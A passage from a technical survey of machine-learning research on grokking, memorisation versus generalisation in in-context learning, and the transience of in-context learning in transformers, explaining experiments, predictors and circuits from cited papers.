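A grokked model can still help train another through *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing model's outputs. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that distillation from a grokked model allowed a second model to grok on a different data distribution, even though it had too little data to do so by itself. This differs from the transfer that failed above because the second model has the first model's outputs to imitate while it learns.

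### How reliable grokking is

Many descriptions of grokking rely on a few training runs, and small changes can make a large difference. Manir and Rupa repeated the two-layer experiment with five random seeds. Three runs passed 99% test accuracy between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one took 212,000 steps, and one had still not reached that accuracy after 400,000. None of the five runs with four layers succeeded at the same settings. But a wider four-layer network with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay succeeded in all five runs, so depth alone does not explain the earlier failures.

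Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured the effect of even smaller changes. The model was a small transformer, with 11,856 weights, trained on addition modulo 10. A run counted as grokking if accuracy on held-out pairs reached 70% at any point. Ootani ran each of 300 seeds twice, once with one CPU thread and once with four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds up long sums, which affects how it rounds them. The outcome differed between the two runs for 49 seeds, and one seed fell from 80% accuracy to zero. The total number of successes hardly changed, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, again with almost no effect on the total.

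A single run therefore cannot show whether a change in the training method helps or prevents grokking. Before repeating the runs with more seeds, Ootani saw signs that graphics processors suppress grokking and that the model could not learn some tasks, but neither turned out to be true. For example, the model never learned to compute (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 from 8% of the possible inputs, but succeeded on all five seeds with 40%. Rounding may matter less in larger models. In this small one, held-out accuracy also lagged only briefly behind training accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence about whether a network generalises than about long delays before it does.

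Ootani's experiments also show how a lookup table can be mistaken for a rule. On the same task, a single network with 160 training examples failed on all ten seeds. Ootani then split the task between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, with 80 examples each. With suitable weight decay, the pair passed the 70% threshold on all ten seeds. But there are only 100 possible pairs of digits, so 80 examples cover most of the table. On one seed, the addition network had memorised its table. The pair was 97% accurate when that network had seen the two intermediate results together in training and 10% accurate, the level of guessing, when it had not.

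A network may also lose a rule after learning it. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes training that continued on the same data for about ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose as usual but eventually collapsed. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found a substantial late drop in two kinds of network, and weight decay reduced it in one of them.

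### Whether grokking happens in realistic training

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking is not a practical concern in training leading models, because it occurs mainly on small algorithmic data sets, usually weakens as the data set grows, and had not been found in its standard form in realistic settings despite attempts. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that this required greatly enlarged starting weights. They add that the change often looks less dramatic when plotted as loss rather than accuracy. They still consider grokking useful for testing broader theories of how networks learn.

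Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, say that grokking occurs in the pretraining of a practical language model. They examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its training. Most research on grokking uses many passes through a small data set, but OLMoE went through its training text roughly once, so they changed the definition of grokking. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They measured generalisation by the model's success on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge, after giving it some extra training in following instructions.

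Li, Fan and Zhou grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and benchmark questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then matched groups with similar content. In the matched groups, accuracy jumped some time after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. They call this "local" grokking. They found no point at which the model had memorised most of its data and then suddenly improved on most questions.

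The sharp jumps are partly a result of the grouping. If a group contains the questions that become consistently correct at a certain point, accuracy on that group must jump then, even if the model's overall improvement is smooth. The grouping does not fix the length of the delay in the same way, but the researchers concentrated on the passages that the model memorised earliest, which left the most time for a delay to appear. "Memorised" also means something different here, because the loss on a passage can be low before the model has ever seen it. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation.

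Their results are therefore compatible with the claim that standard grokking has not appeared in realistic training, but they show that a language model can keep improving on benchmarks after its loss on related training text has stopped falling. The model's internal processing of different passages also became more similar during that time, which suggests it was still reorganising what it had learned.

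*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) makes a more cautious comparison, following models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights early in pretraining and testing them on five kinds of grammatical contrast. It divides the test examples into two sets according to the models' exposure to related material in the training text. Accuracy consistently became high on the set that stands in for training data before it did on the other set. The training text may still have contained other examples of the relevant grammatical rule, so the second set is not unseen in the way held-out sums are.

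## In-context learning: recognising trained tasks or inferring new ones

A network that groks modular addition learns one rule and stores it in its weights. During in-context learning, the rule changes from one input to the next, so the network must either recognise a task from training or infer the task from the examples alone.

### Two ideal predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual experiment as training on a finite mixture of tasks. The experimenter draws D tasks from a wider family, such as D coins with different biases, and keeps them fixed. The number D is called the task diversity. Each training sequence contains fresh data from one of these tasks, chosen at random, and the network must predict each item from the ones before it. An ordinary held-out test uses new sequences from the same D tasks, so a network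 that can only recognise trained tasks will pass it.

Let f_w(x | s) be the probability that task w produces the item x after the sequence s, and let p(w | s) be the probability that s came from task w. The memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G are

M(x | s) = Σ p(w | s) f_w(x | s), summed over the D trained tasks,

G(x | s) = ∫ p(w | s) f_w(x | s) dw, over the whole family.

M and G are both averages over tasks, weighted by how well each task fits the sequence. M averages over only the trained tasks, while G averages over every task in the family.

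Suppose training used two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and the wider family contains every bias from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After a heads and b tails, the odds favour the 0.8 coin by 4^(a−b) to 1, because each head is four times as likely with that coin and each tail four times as likely with the other. The generalising predictor gives the next toss a probability of (a+1)/(a+b+2) of landing heads.

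If a fair coin lands heads six times in ten flips, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin over the 0.2 coin, so the memorising predictor gives heads on the next flip a probability of (16 × 0.8 + 0.2)/17, or 0.76. The generalising predictor gives 7/12, or 0.58.

| Coin | Flips so far | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 6 heads in 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
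| Fair | 52 heads in 100 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Fair | 48 heads in 100 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Trained (0.8) | 7 heads in 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

On an untrained coin, more flips bring the generalising predictor closer to the true bias, but the memorising predictor becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Four fewer heads in 100 flips would also switch the memorising predictor to the opposite wrong answer. The memorising predictor does better on a trained coin, because recognising one of two known coins takes fewer flips than estimating an unknown bias.

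Wurgaft and colleagues place a trained network between the two predictors with a relative distance. If h stands for the network's predictions and d for a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, then

r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M) and d_rel = (r + 1)/2.

A network that matches the generalising predictor scores 0, and one that matches the memorising predictor scores 1. In the ten-flip example, a network that gave heads a probability of 0.72 would score about 0.75. A network equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so interpreting the score also requires the absolute distances.

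Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on a version of the coin task with more outcomes, on linear regression and on a classification task. In all three, one of the two predictors described the network well under most conditions. This was usually the memorising predictor when there were few training tasks and the generalising predictor when there were many, although the length of training also mattered.

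### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how task diversity affects in-context learning of linear regression. Each task is a vector w of eight weights, and each sequence contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y = w·x plus noise of variance 0.25. The researchers trained transformers on a fixed set of weight vectors drawn from a normal distribution, then tested them on new vectors from the same distribution.

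Both ideal predictors have exact formulas here. The memorising predictor averages the trained vectors, giving vector w_i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²),

where the sum covers the examples so far. A vector that fits the examples badly therefore counts for almost nothing. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples while pulling the weights towards zero:

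w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far, y the targets, and I is the identity matrix. This formula does not refer to the trained vectors at all.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks performed like the memorising predictor, close to perfect on trained tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, their performance gradually approached that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more sequences per task. This encouraged memorising up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, the extra data made the networks more like ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would still have had a lower training loss.

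One possible explanation is that a network trained on so many tasks remembers each of them only roughly. The researchers tested this by blurring the memorising predictor's trained vectors by the amount that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. Capacity does have some effect, however. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered it but made performance worse.

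The threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore handle tasks that fall between its training tasks even when the training tasks are not densely packed.

Researchers disagree about whether the change above the threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller network for two million steps and found the threshold in the same place. In the coin-like task of Wurgaft and colleagues, networks kept drifting slowly towards the memorising predictor even at high diversity. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives both behaviours from equations. In its model, the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

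### Four circuits for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits behind the two strategies. Their tasks were ten-state Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A two-layer transformer had to predict the next state of a sequence from one of the training chains.

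Gibson and colleagues found that a network can memorise or generalise, using either the frequency of each state or the frequency of each pair of neighbouring states. Each of the four combinations has its own circuit.

| Phase | Basis of the prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from single states | How often each state has occurred | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feedforward network turns the average into a prediction |
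| Memorising from single states | The trained chains with similar state frequencies | The feedforward networks combine the same average with the current state and retrieve stored probabilities |
| Generalising from pairs | What followed the current state earlier | The first attention layer attaches to each state the one before it, and the second finds matches with the current state |
| Memorising from pairs | The trained chains with similar transitions | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and a feedforward network decodes the result |

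The circuit that generalises from pairs is an induction head. After the sequence A B A C A B A, it gives B a probability of about two thirds because B followed two of the three earlier As. It needs no stored information about any chain.

To find these circuits, the researchers treated the network as a graph in which each attention or feedforward block sends vectors to later blocks.

1. Run the network normally and save the vector that travels along each edge of the graph.
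2. Replace the vector on one edge with its average over a batch of inputs, which removes whatever was specific to the current sequence.
3. Measure how much the network's prediction changes.
4. Restore that edge and repeat the test on the next one.

The edges with a large effect form the circuit. Networks restricted to these circuits, after minor alterations, retained much of their performance.

In the circuit that memorises from pairs, the averaged code acts as a "task vector" that encodes which chain the sequence came from. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from a sequence produced by chain B into a run on a sequence from chain A, the network predicted the next state with chain B's probabilities. This is strong evidence that the network had recognised a stored chain instead of estimating the transitions from scratch.

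### A race and a capacity limit

The experiments point to two diversity thresholds with different causes. Below about 94 chains, the network goes straight from generalising with single states to memorising. Above that number, it forms an induction head first. The researchers explain this by how quickly each circuit forms. Memorising takes longer with more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time regardless. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, and the other then receives a weaker training signal.

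Two interventions supported this explanation. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, and it rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or did not form one during the experiment.

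The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, a network generalises first and eventually memorises. Above the upper threshold, it should generalise indefinitely, because it cannot store and retrieve the chains well enough to gain from memorising. No finite experiment can confirm this directly, so the researchers extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how quickly the time before memorising grew with the number of chains. Another estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

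In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector reduced the upper threshold by a factor of ten. The same circuit could also generalise when it was trained on many chains and had a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, one for each ordered pair of states, so a circuit's layout does not determine whether a network memorises.

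A single network can also use both strategies. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, among other tasks. On rolls from trained dice, the networks' activations were close to a weighted average of one vector per die, with weights close to the memorising predictor's probabilities for those dice. On rolls from new dice, the networks represented the statistics of the rolls in directions almost at right angles to those vectors. These directions appeared only when training included enough dice. A relative distance measured on trained tasks may therefore poorly predict what the same network does on new ones.

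### Tasks outside the training region

Raventós and colleagues tested networks on weight vectors they had not met in training, but drew these from the same distribution that supplied the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Their tasks were weight vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained the network only on vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed "pole", then tested it at every angle up to the opposite pole.

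The networks did well inside the training region and worse outside it when the training angle was below about 120°. They did almost equally well everywhere when it was about 120° or more. Noise in the targets moved this transition to about 135°, but changing the number of layers or dimensions left it near 120°.

The part of the sphere left out of training is smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a region extending 120° from the pole covers about 94% of the surface. In three dimensions it covers 75%, and the transition occurred at a similar angle, so generalisation does not require almost complete coverage. Even so, the experiment shows networks generalising to the rest of a task family after training on most of it.

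Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks spread over angles from 15° to 180°. Networks trained on few tasks over a wide region failed even on new tasks within that region. Those trained on many tasks in a narrow region handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Networks generalised to the whole sphere only when trained on many widely spread tasks.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures diversity in terms of low-dimensional subspaces, such as planes within a larger space. It too finds, in theory and in experiments with GPT-2 models, that enough diversity lets a network generalise to regions with zero probability in training.

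Transformers clearly failed to generalise across a different kind of gap. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on 20-dimensional regression problems with inputs confined to a random ten-dimensional subspace. Errors rose sharply on inputs from the ten remaining dimensions. Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Goddard and colleagues suggest that their own networks succeeded because the tasks they left out still had something in common with the training tasks. The test vectors here had no such overlap, because they were at right angles to those used in training.

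### Staying within familiar functions

Networks also have trouble with types of function they weren't trained on. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then gave each model examples of the other two types.

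With enough examples, each model performed about as well as a function of the type it was trained on, fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. A model trained on linear functions, for example, handled quadratic data much as a best linear fit would. Its error peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of dimensions, as is known to happen in linear regression. Training on more varied functions of the same type did not help.

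Language models can often learn to classify text with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which looks like learning a new task. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this by finding a similar example in the prompt and copying its label. In their experiments, small models trained on many labels could use labels they had not seen in training, but only when the function that assigned the labels was of a type they had been trained on.

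They also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Each prompt paired words with one of ten labels, assigned by a random linear rule applied to the model's own word embeddings. The model's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same word had already appeared with its label, so that it only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 model trained specifically on the random rules learned to apply them, so a transformer can learn the task. The test is weak evidence about larger models, and few practical tasks resemble a random rule on embeddings.

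### Matching least squares without computing it

Early results suggested that transformers contain general regression algorithms. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can implement gradient descent and ridge regression. It also found that trained networks' predictions closely matched those of standard methods, including ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the examples.

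Hill and colleagues' experiments count against this interpretation. Ordinary least squares has no training distribution, so it works equally well in familiar and unfamiliar subspaces. The transformers did not work equally well in both, nor did they behave like least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input.

Even on familiar inputs, the transformers' error on noiseless data remained several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. Enough examples of such data determine the weights exactly, so the error of least squares falls almost to zero. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, similarly report that the mean squared error of transformers levels off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple methods such as gradient descent.

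Low precision alone would be compatible with an approximate regression algorithm. Hill and colleagues found that ridge regression was also far less precise than ordinary least squares. The failure in the unfamiliar subspace is stronger evidence against this explanation, because neither ridge regression nor ordinary least squares depends on a trained subspace. The results of Wang and colleagues conflict with this failure less than they first appear to, because they changed the functions but kept the inputs familiar. A network may approximate regression over the inputs it was trained on without having an algorithm that works on any input.

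Hill and colleagues also found that the network's final activations for familiar prompts varied mainly along the same two directions. They used this pattern to define a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. The network's errors tended to be lower on prompts that fitted the pattern better.

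### Memorising as the optimal solution

The training objective measures only the loss on the training tasks, and no predictor has a lower expected loss on them than one that memorises them, so a network that does this has not necessarily learned badly. Raventós and colleagues conclude that a network must depart from this optimum to solve new tasks. Likewise, in the experiments of Goddard and colleagues with spherical regions, a predictor that was optimal for the training region would give zero probability to every task outside it. The networks did well outside the region only because they had not become optimal.

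Memorising therefore resembles the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on surgical ink, where the best predictor for the training data uses the misleading cue. Memorising counts as a shortcut only if the intended rule covers the wider family. For someone who will only ever use the two trained coins, the memorising predictor is better because it needs fewer flips.

Wurgaft and colleagues object to Raventós and colleagues' description of the generalising networks as "non-Bayesian". The generalising predictor is optimal for the wider family of tasks, and a preference for simpler predictors can make it a rational choice even when training covers only part of that family. Both groups agree that the memorising predictor fits the training tasks better.

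A trainer who wants the wider family can change which tasks the data contain, but this also has drawbacks. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) studied heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme tasks are relatively common. These distributions help a network identify the right task when the test tasks differ from those in training, but they make it generalise less well when training data are limited.

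## Why in-context learning can fade as training continues

Memorising its training tasks gives a network the lowest possible loss on them, but it may take a long time to learn to do so. Until then, the network may be able to solve new tasks from the examples in its input. It can later lose this ability even though its training loss keeps falling, which researchers call transience. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes transience as the opposite of grokking, because the more general solution comes first.

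### An image task with two solutions

Singh and colleagues used 20 images of each of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each training sequence contains eight labelled images followed by a ninth whose label the transformer has to predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can use in-context learning, finding a match and copying its label. But each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead store the labels in its weights.

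Both strategies give the right answer in training, so the researchers used altered sequences to tell them apart. In the test of in-context learning, the sequence shows two characters labelled 0 and 1 at random, so stored labels don't help and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the test of in-weights learning, none of the eight images shows the same character as the ninth, so only a stored label can help.

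A 12-layer network, trained for up to 50 million steps, became good at the in-context test and then gradually lost the ability. Its accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose, and its training loss continued to fall. Accuracy on ordinary training sequences was 100%, so an in-distribution test would not have shown the change. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

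The table shows how several changes affected in-context learning.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images of each character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slower decline |
| A few characters extremely common | In-context learning never appeared |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
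| Wider network | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline in the time tested |

The penalty on large weights was the most effective, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than storing the labels. In grokking, weight decay similarly favours the general rule over the lookup table. But the penalty left the network with little or no in-weights learning, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Penalising only the feedforward layers or only the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Earlier research had located stored facts mainly in feedforward layers, so this result fits the idea that in-context learning fades because it competes with stored labels.

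### Why stored labels can have a lower loss

Both strategies can reach 100% accuracy, but the loss also depends on how much probability the network gives the right label. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention always gives some weight to the wrong images, so some probability goes to their labels. Using a stored label avoids this error.

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model that chooses between in-context and in-weights learning for each input. The error of in-context learning depends on the number of irrelevant examples in the input, and more training cannot remove it. The avoidable error of in-weights learning shrinks roughly as log(N)/N, where N is the number of times the input has appeared in training. The model should therefore switch to stored answers earlier for common inputs than for rare ones.

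Small transformers behaved this way, losing in-context learning sooner for common classes. When Chan and colleagues added enough noise to the inputs to make the classes hard to memorise, in-context learning did not fade. Their theory does not settle what happens when both strategies can perform equally well, and they found cases in which in-context learning persisted.

### A hybrid strategy

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. They used 12,800 characters and shortened each sequence to two labelled images and a query. The network's final strategy was a hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network uses its weights to recall which label belongs to the query, but it can give that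 label only if the label appears in the input.

Suppose characters X, Y and Z had the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, and the query shows X. The table shows the answer each strategy gives.

| Labelled images in the input | In-context | Hybrid | Pure in-weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | Guess | 24 |
| Y is 24, Z is 26 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
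| Y is 25, Z is 26 | Guess | Guess | 24 |
| X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

After training, the network chose correctly between the two labels in 98.7% of sequences like the third row, but did barely better than chance on those like the fourth. A test for purely stored labels would therefore have missed most of what the network had learned. In the last row, which shows which strategy is dominant, the network answered 25 early in training and later switched to 24.

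### Shared parts

The two strategies use almost the same second layer. In-context learning uses induction heads. The first layer attaches each image to the label after it, and the second layer copies the label whose image matches the query. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, so each label carries information only about itself. The second layer then finds the label that belonged to the query in training and copies it.

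To check this, the researchers combined the first layer from different points in training with the second layer from the end of training. After the earliest stage, each combination behaved much like the complete network had at the point its first layer came from. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's strategy stopped changing.

Sharing a layer also helps in-context learning appear. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished ordinary training.

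That layer had already been through a period of in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with networks trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could handle. Second layers saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences still made in-context learning possible, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the hybrid strategy was fully formed, returning to ordinary training data did not produce in-context learning. In this task, in-context learning therefore depends on a partly developed version of the strategy that later replaces it.

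### A minimal mathematical model

The researchers reduced these interactions to four vectors that gradient descent adjusts towards the targets a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*. Vector a stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning, d for the first-layer part of the hybrid, and b and c for the shared second layer. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are present. The constant μ is the small error that in-context learning cannot remove, and α penalises having both first-layer parts at once.

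The effect is easier to follow with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose every target is 1, b and c are already correct, and μ and α are both 0.1, their values in the paper's simulation.

| Stage | a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy works | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning works | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The hybrid begins to form | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The hybrid has replaced it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

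In-context learning comes first in the simulation because a has only 20 entries, while d has 160 and so is slower to learn. In-context learning removes most of the loss, but the remaining loss of 0.1 still pushes d upwards. As d grows, the last term of the loss pushes a back towards zero. If μ were zero, the loss would already be zero at the second stage and nothing would push a back down.

This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as accurate as the hybrid. To test this, the researchers trained networks on sequences in which one of the labelled images was identical to the query, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and the 12-layer network from 2023.

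Making models rely more on context also has drawbacks. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models with similar examples in the input made them more likely to copy labels and less accurate when no close example was available. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that on some synthetic tasks, training with more examples in the input made models depend on those examples instead of learning the rule in their weights.

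### A changing mixture of algorithms

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied transience in two-layer transformers trained on ten-state Markov chains. They compared the networks with the four strategies that Gibson and colleagues later traced to circuits: memorising or generalising, from either single states or pairs of states. They approximated the network's predictions p as a weighted mixture of the four,

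p ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄,

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. At each point in training, they chose the weights that best matched the network's predictions on sequences from the training chains. The fit was almost perfect.

With 64 training chains, the network first generalised from single states and then from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it began to shift slowly towards memorising from pairs, which takes longer to learn but predicts the training chains better. The loss on the training chains fell smoothly throughout, but the error on new chains dropped when the network began to generalise from pairs and rose again as it shifted to memorising.

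Park and colleagues predicted this rise by keeping the mixture's weights from the training chains and calculating how it would perform on new chains, without any further fitting. This is good evidence that the shift between strategies causes the decline, although the method works only if the researcher already knows the candidate strategies. The network's internals also gave some support, because the researchers could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from feedforward neurons after memorising had taken over, but not while the network was generalising.

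Width had a different effect here than in the image task. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains to generalise from pairs at all, probably because it could memorise more quickly. Extra width may therefore reduce competition between strategies in the image task but speed up memorisation in this one.

### Transience without competing circuits

Competition between circuits cannot explain every case. Wurgaft and colleagues saw in-context learning fade in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads. Turnbull and Simon saw the same in models with fixed internal features, which cannot build new circuits during training (*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, 2026).

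They studied the linear regression task of Raventós and colleagues and wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of increasingly complex terms. The simplest term uses only the average of the training tasks. Adding the next important term gives approximately ridge regression, which is the generalising predictor. Later terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and move predictions closer to those tasks. The models learned the terms in roughly this order. On this account, a model generalises when it has learned the early terms but not yet the later ones that complete the memorising predictor. In one experiment, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a million samples and rose again after about ten million.

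Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. They adjusted the sets of tasks to remove details that the later terms depend on. Removing some of these details delayed memorising, and removing more kept the network generalising throughout training. The number of tasks stayed the same, so task diversity alone does not determine when in-context learning fades. The theory covers only linear regression, and the researchers leave natural language to future work.

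### Losing the ability to use unfamiliar words

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) divides in-context learning into two kinds. Conditional in-context learning works with words the model knows. Structural in-context learning also works when random numbers replace a word's embedding, so the model has to rely on the structure of the text. Similarly, a reader who has never seen the words "gluck" and "wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

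One experiment used saved versions of MultiBERT, a set of language models trained on books and Wikipedia. A probe that could tell nouns from adjectives was tested on sentences in which random embeddings replaced both the noun and the adjective. Its accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. With familiar words, the models also came to rely less on context, but much more slowly.

In smaller models trained on an artificial grammar task, structural in-context learning disappeared while conditional in-context learning usually remained. The embeddings of nouns and adjectives had moved into separate clusters, far from their random starting values, so a random embedding was unlike anything the later layers normally received. Stronger weight decay did not help preserve structural in-context learning.

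The remedy that worked was to reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps. The network could then no longer depend on what it had stored about each word, and it kept its ability to handle new words. But this also prevents the embeddings from retaining useful information, so Anand and colleagues also tried resetting them only during the first part of training. With suitable settings, the network then memorised common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones.

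They also fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps, each time replacing about 10% of the words with random embeddings and then restoring the original ones. They tested the model on completing arguments of the form "All X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are ...". When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with familiar tokens hardly changed.

### Evidence from language models

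The clearest evidence that in-context learning fades in naturally trained language models comes from tests with unseen tokens. Anand and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia-1.4B, as well as MultiBERT, on the same kind of argument. Accuracy with an unseen token rose and then fell below chance, but accuracy with familiar tokens kept improving until it was nearly perfect. The unseen tokens had random embeddings, which makes this an extreme test, since most words in real text have had at least some training.

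General in-context learning seems to improve during pretraining. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested Pythia models of several sizes throughout training on a range of in-context tasks. Performance improved gradually on complex tasks and more abruptly on simple pattern-matching. The models did worse with rarer tokens, but this gap tended to stabilise rather than widen. Natural language has a large vocabulary with many rare words, and both properties slowed the decline of in-context learning in the image experiments. In-context learning could therefore still fade with much longer training, but these results do not show that it does.

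Further training on different data can also damage in-context learning, though for other reasons. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque text. They tested whether the model could infer simple rules from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 20.1% with Basque alone but only to 43.4% when a fifth of the text was English, even though both versions predicted Basque text about equally well. With Basque alone, accuracy dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and then partly recovered. This pattern makes the sudden change of data a more likely cause than a slow takeover by a better-fitting strategy.

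In a smaller test, Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorise where eight people live. When the prompt gave a different city, the original model always followed the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised answer. This shows that training on a few facts can make a model favour memorised answers over the prompt, but it doesn't show a general loss of in-context learning.

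Fine-tuning may not have to damage in-context learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows that training all the attention weights of a simplified transformer to improve its answers without examples can harm its ability to learn from examples. Training only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, improves those answers and preserves that ability.

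## Shortcuts that language models take from the examples in a prompt

The examples in a prompt act as a very small training set. More than one rule usually fits them, so a language model can pick up an unintended rule from the prompt alone. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by planting misleading cues in the examples.

### Planted triggers

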